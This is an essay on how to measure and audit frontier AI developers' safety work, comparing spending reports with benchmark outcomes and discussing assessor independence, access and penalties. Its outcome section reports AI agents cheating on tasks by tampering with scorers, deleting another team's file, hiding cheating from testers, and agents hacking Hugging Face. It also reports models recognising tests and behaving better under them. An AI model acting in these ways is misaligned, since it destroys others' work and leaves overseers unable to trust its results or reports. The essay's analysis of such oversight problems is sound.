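A standard can put joint work on its own line so that readers who distrust it can ignore it. Ren and colleagues' main recommendation, that creators of new safety benchmarks publish each benchmark's correlation with capability, would help readers in the same way. Neither step would establish whether a project reduced danger overall, because that requires estimating what the developer and its rivals would have built without the project.

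### Counting results instead of effort

Comparing developers by their safety spending favors wasteful ones. A developer that spends $200 million and fails to make its agents reliable looks ten times as committed as one that succeeds with $20 million. The public cares about how the models behave, so measuring that directly might seem better.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026, is a good example of the alternative. It publishes results on 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still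 using.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

No spending report could give a customer this information. The largest gaps are too wide to be chance, but the smaller ones could be. Each score is an average over only 25 scenarios. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be much smaller than it looks.

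The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this stops outsiders from checking them. It pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

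Other measurements of cheating look much worse. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated and most did not admit it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises and found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful attempts. Kouremetis notes that the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3 percent of the logs it audited from one such set of exercises.

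Part of that difference could come from the audits using different denominators. Suppose models make 1,000 attempts and succeed in 400, cheating in 148 of the successes. An auditor could report those 148 cases as 37 percent of successes or about 15 percent of attempts. Outcome measures therefore need rules on what counts as cheating and which denominator to use, much as spending figures need a rule on what to include.

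Better rules wouldn't remove the limits of the tests themselves. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can't set an upper bound on what a model can do. If testers fail to get a dangerous answer, the model may lack the ability, or they may not have found the right prompt. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that models can also increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Emissions testing has had this problem too. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory test and run cleaner during it, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

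Outcome measures are clearly better for someone choosing a model today, but less useful for judging whether a developer is preparing for risks that no current test covers. A company could close its interpretability team without changing its next cheating score, but the cut would show up in its spending. The objection is therefore a much better reason to publish outcomes alongside spending than to stop counting spending.

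### Too few developers for a statistic

Publishing only totals keeps each firm's answers to an R&D survey confidential when thousands of firms respond. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law, counts roughly five frontier developers, so totals would give them less protection.

Suppose five developers spend $400 million, $60 million, $20 million, $12 million and $8 million on safety research, and the office publishes the total of $500 million. The second-largest can subtract its own $60 million and learn that the largest spends no more than $440 million, which is 10 percent above the true figure. Statistical offices normally withhold a total that lets one respondent estimate another's figure this closely.

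A statistical office could hide the five frontier developers in a larger group, such as all software companies, but readers could learn very little about them from the total. It could also ask the five to waive confidentiality, though any of them could refuse.

However, disclosure can name individual companies instead of reporting only totals, as emissions reports, cybersecurity filings and mine-safety records do. As a compromise, Khan suggests that developers publish redacted safety reports and give a regulator the full versions in confidence. A spending standard could work the same way, with developers publishing their spending in a few broad categories and giving the regulator project-level detail.

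The objection therefore rules out an official statistic as the main source of information on frontier developers, but not reports by individual companies. A statistic could still cover safety research at universities, non-profit organisations and smaller companies, which are more numerous. However, naming each developer gives companies more reason to inflate their figures than a confidential survey would, because journalists may compare them with those of rivals.

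### Harms that affect neither shareholders nor the whole world

Suppose criminals use a developer's voice model to imitate people's relatives and steal $3,000 from each of 10,000 families. The $30 million loss is far too small to affect the share price of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so under a financial materiality standard the developer could leave out both the fraud and what it spent trying to prevent it.

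A law limited to catastrophic risks could also miss the fraud. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposal concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. It leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud, lost jobs and harm to consumers. She finds this scope defensible because catastrophes are the worst outcomes, but also convenient for developers because most AI regulation addresses the harms it leaves out.

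The objection applies when financial materiality is the only test, but disclosure can cover such harms in other ways. Legislators can name what companies must report instead of relying on a materiality test, as Congress did for mine safety. They could also adopt impact materiality, though this would lead to the longer reports that critics of the European rules complained about.

A standard for safety spending would have to list the harms that count. A developer with a large anti-fraud team would appear to spend a lot on safety under a broad list, but little under one limited to catastrophes. Reporting separate figures for catastrophic and other harms would avoid much of the dispute over what to count, although some work, such as protecting model weights, would belong in both.

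### Rules that take years and methods that take months

AI safety work might change so quickly that a committee's definition of it is out of date by the time it is finished. Thirteen years passed between the last two editions of the Frascati Manual, and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol expects to replace its 2004 corporate standard in 2028. AI developers can adopt a new training method in months. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the models and the software around them.

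A correctly reported spending figure, such as $50 million for 2026, stays correct when new models are released. The list of activities that count as safety spending can become outdated, but the principle behind it may last much longer. The core of the OECD's definition of R&D has hardly changed since 1970, and in 2025 the OECD issued guidance on machine learning instead of waiting for a new edition of its manual. A safety standard could similarly keep a stable definition and update its list of examples every few months.

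The growing share of research that AI systems do is a bigger problem for safety figures. IT之家 reported in 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI R&D work. Suppose a safety team shrinks from 50 researchers to 25 in a year, but each remaining researcher directs agents that run experiments all night. A staff count would show safety effort falling by half, even though the number of experiments might have tripled.

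Money and compute are better measures of work done by AI agents, but they need new rules too. If the agents cost a developer $2 million to run and customers would have paid $10 million for the same use, the developer could argue for reporting either amount. An accountant would probably choose the cost, which is harder to inflate. Even then, if the price of computing fell, a developer's safety spending could drop while its research grew. Reporting compute alongside money would let readers see this.

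Automation could even make purpose easier to document. A researcher may never write down the reason for an experiment, but an agent usually starts from written instructions, which the developer can keep with a date and a record of the computing used. Tax authorities want a similar record from companies that claim relief on research. But a company that wants to report a higher figure for safety work could add the word "safety" to every instruction, so an assessor would have to compare the instructions with what the agents did.

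Staff counts will therefore probably become useless as a measure of safety effort. A standard that measures spending and compute could survive, provided someone has the authority to update its examples quickly.

### An audit before the criteria

Assurance needs agreed criteria, records, access, qualified assessors, and consequences for false figures. AI developers have some of these, but mostly in an early or voluntary form.

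On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU generally rely on developers' own assessments and disclosures (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The Illinois law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The audits don't become compulsory until January 1, 2028, which leaves time to work out what the auditors should check.

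OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law includes annual audits. Khan reviewed the proposal provision by provision and found that the measurement methods, definitions and assessor institutions it depends on mostly don't exist yet. For example, the proposal doesn't define "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all use the concept. Khan compares this with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

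She also notes that the audit would test whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. An audit that checked safety spending against the developer's own definition of such spending would have the same weakness.

Criteria for testing models are developing faster than criteria for classifying spending as safety. In July 2026 nine national governments and the EU issued the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK's AISI expects such guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. That would help with outcome measures, but it wouldn't help an accountant decide how much of a training run to count as safety.

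AI developers have better records to work from. They already track computing jobs because computing is so expensive, and Anthropic has shown that a company can use those records to break down its computing by purpose. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation in the private information that auditors should see. When something is missing from the records, it is usually the reason for the work.

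### Who would do the checking?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. These organisations depend on the industry in several ways. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, received 6 percent of its 2025 revenue from OpenAI employees and 32 percent from Anthropic employees, all as personal donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It took no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations.

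Transluce publishes these figures under AEF-1, a standard that a group of evaluators wrote for itself. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs at a developer and pending job offers, and donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose access next time if its report is harsh.

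Bak-Coleman goes too far in treating these ties as proof that developers have captured the evaluations, because a conflict of interest doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong. But his point about future access is strong, because disclosure can't remove an evaluator's dependence on the developer for access. Even an evaluator with no donations from the industry would need the developer to grant it access again. A legal right of access would help, and so would having a regulator choose the assessor.

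Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself. The United States uses private assessors for cloud services because there are too many services for officials to examine, but it could examine five AI developers directly. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and because private auditing spreads power over AI more widely. Their preference calls for some caution, since several of them work for organisations that could sell or perform such audits. But Khan supports their point about hiring, as he also expects a government institute to struggle to match the industry's pay.

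The government option looks stronger for auditing spending at a handful of companies. Officials would need accountants, a few researchers who can judge an experiment's purpose, and the right to see the records, but they wouldn't need to invent new tests of dangerous behaviour.

### Access and penalties

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer. Some developers let selected evaluators test models before release, but Apollo Research (2026), itself an evaluator, points out that developers do this voluntarily.

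One investigation in 2026 went much further. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, two staff members from the evaluator METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices over six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, except where noted. Redwood Research calls the exercise an excellent precedent. It shows that outsiders can examine sensitive material inside a developer. But OpenAI agreed to the visit after a public embarrassment, and six days would be a short time to check a year's spending.

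Governments have started to make access a legal right. Draft EU rules would give official evaluators the same levels of access to model weights and the systems that run them as a developer's employees have, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group. The Illinois law also sets rules on auditors' access, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*.

What an auditor can conclude depends on how much access they have. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level. Neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet,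 so even a thorough audit could not currently rule out deliberate relabelling.

Penalties are also modest. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. People harmed by a violation cannot sue under the law. OpenAI's proposal would preserve liability for severe harm, but Khan notes that it doesn't say what standard of care a developer must meet. Listed developers face a more serious threat from securities law if they publish a false figure that matters to investors.

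### What better rules could mend

If every developer wanted to report honestly under one set of rules, their spending figures could be roughly comparable. Legislators can decide which harms count and how large the fines should be, and a government can pay for assessors and give them access. All this takes money and political effort, but no scientific breakthrough.

Even honest developers would not know whether their combined work had made the world safer on balance, and no test could rule out undiscovered dangerous abilities in a model. A standard-setter can't close these gaps with a better definition, though research might narrow them, for example by finding a reliable way to tell when a model recognises that it is being tested.

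Dishonest developers are a separate problem, which rules can reduce but not eliminate. Computing logs show which job ran and for how long, but not why a manager approved it. An employee who was involved in the decision may know the reason. Whistleblower protection could therefore do more to expose relabelling than another audit procedure would. Khan considers it one of the easiest parts of OpenAI's proposal to enact because Congress can copy existing laws.

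Legislators could also make matters worse by overriding state laws too early. OpenAI wants Congress to override those that cover the same risks as the new federal law. Khan warns that if Congress does so before the federal methods and assessors exist, developers would be free of working state laws such as California's SB 53 for years before anything could replace them.
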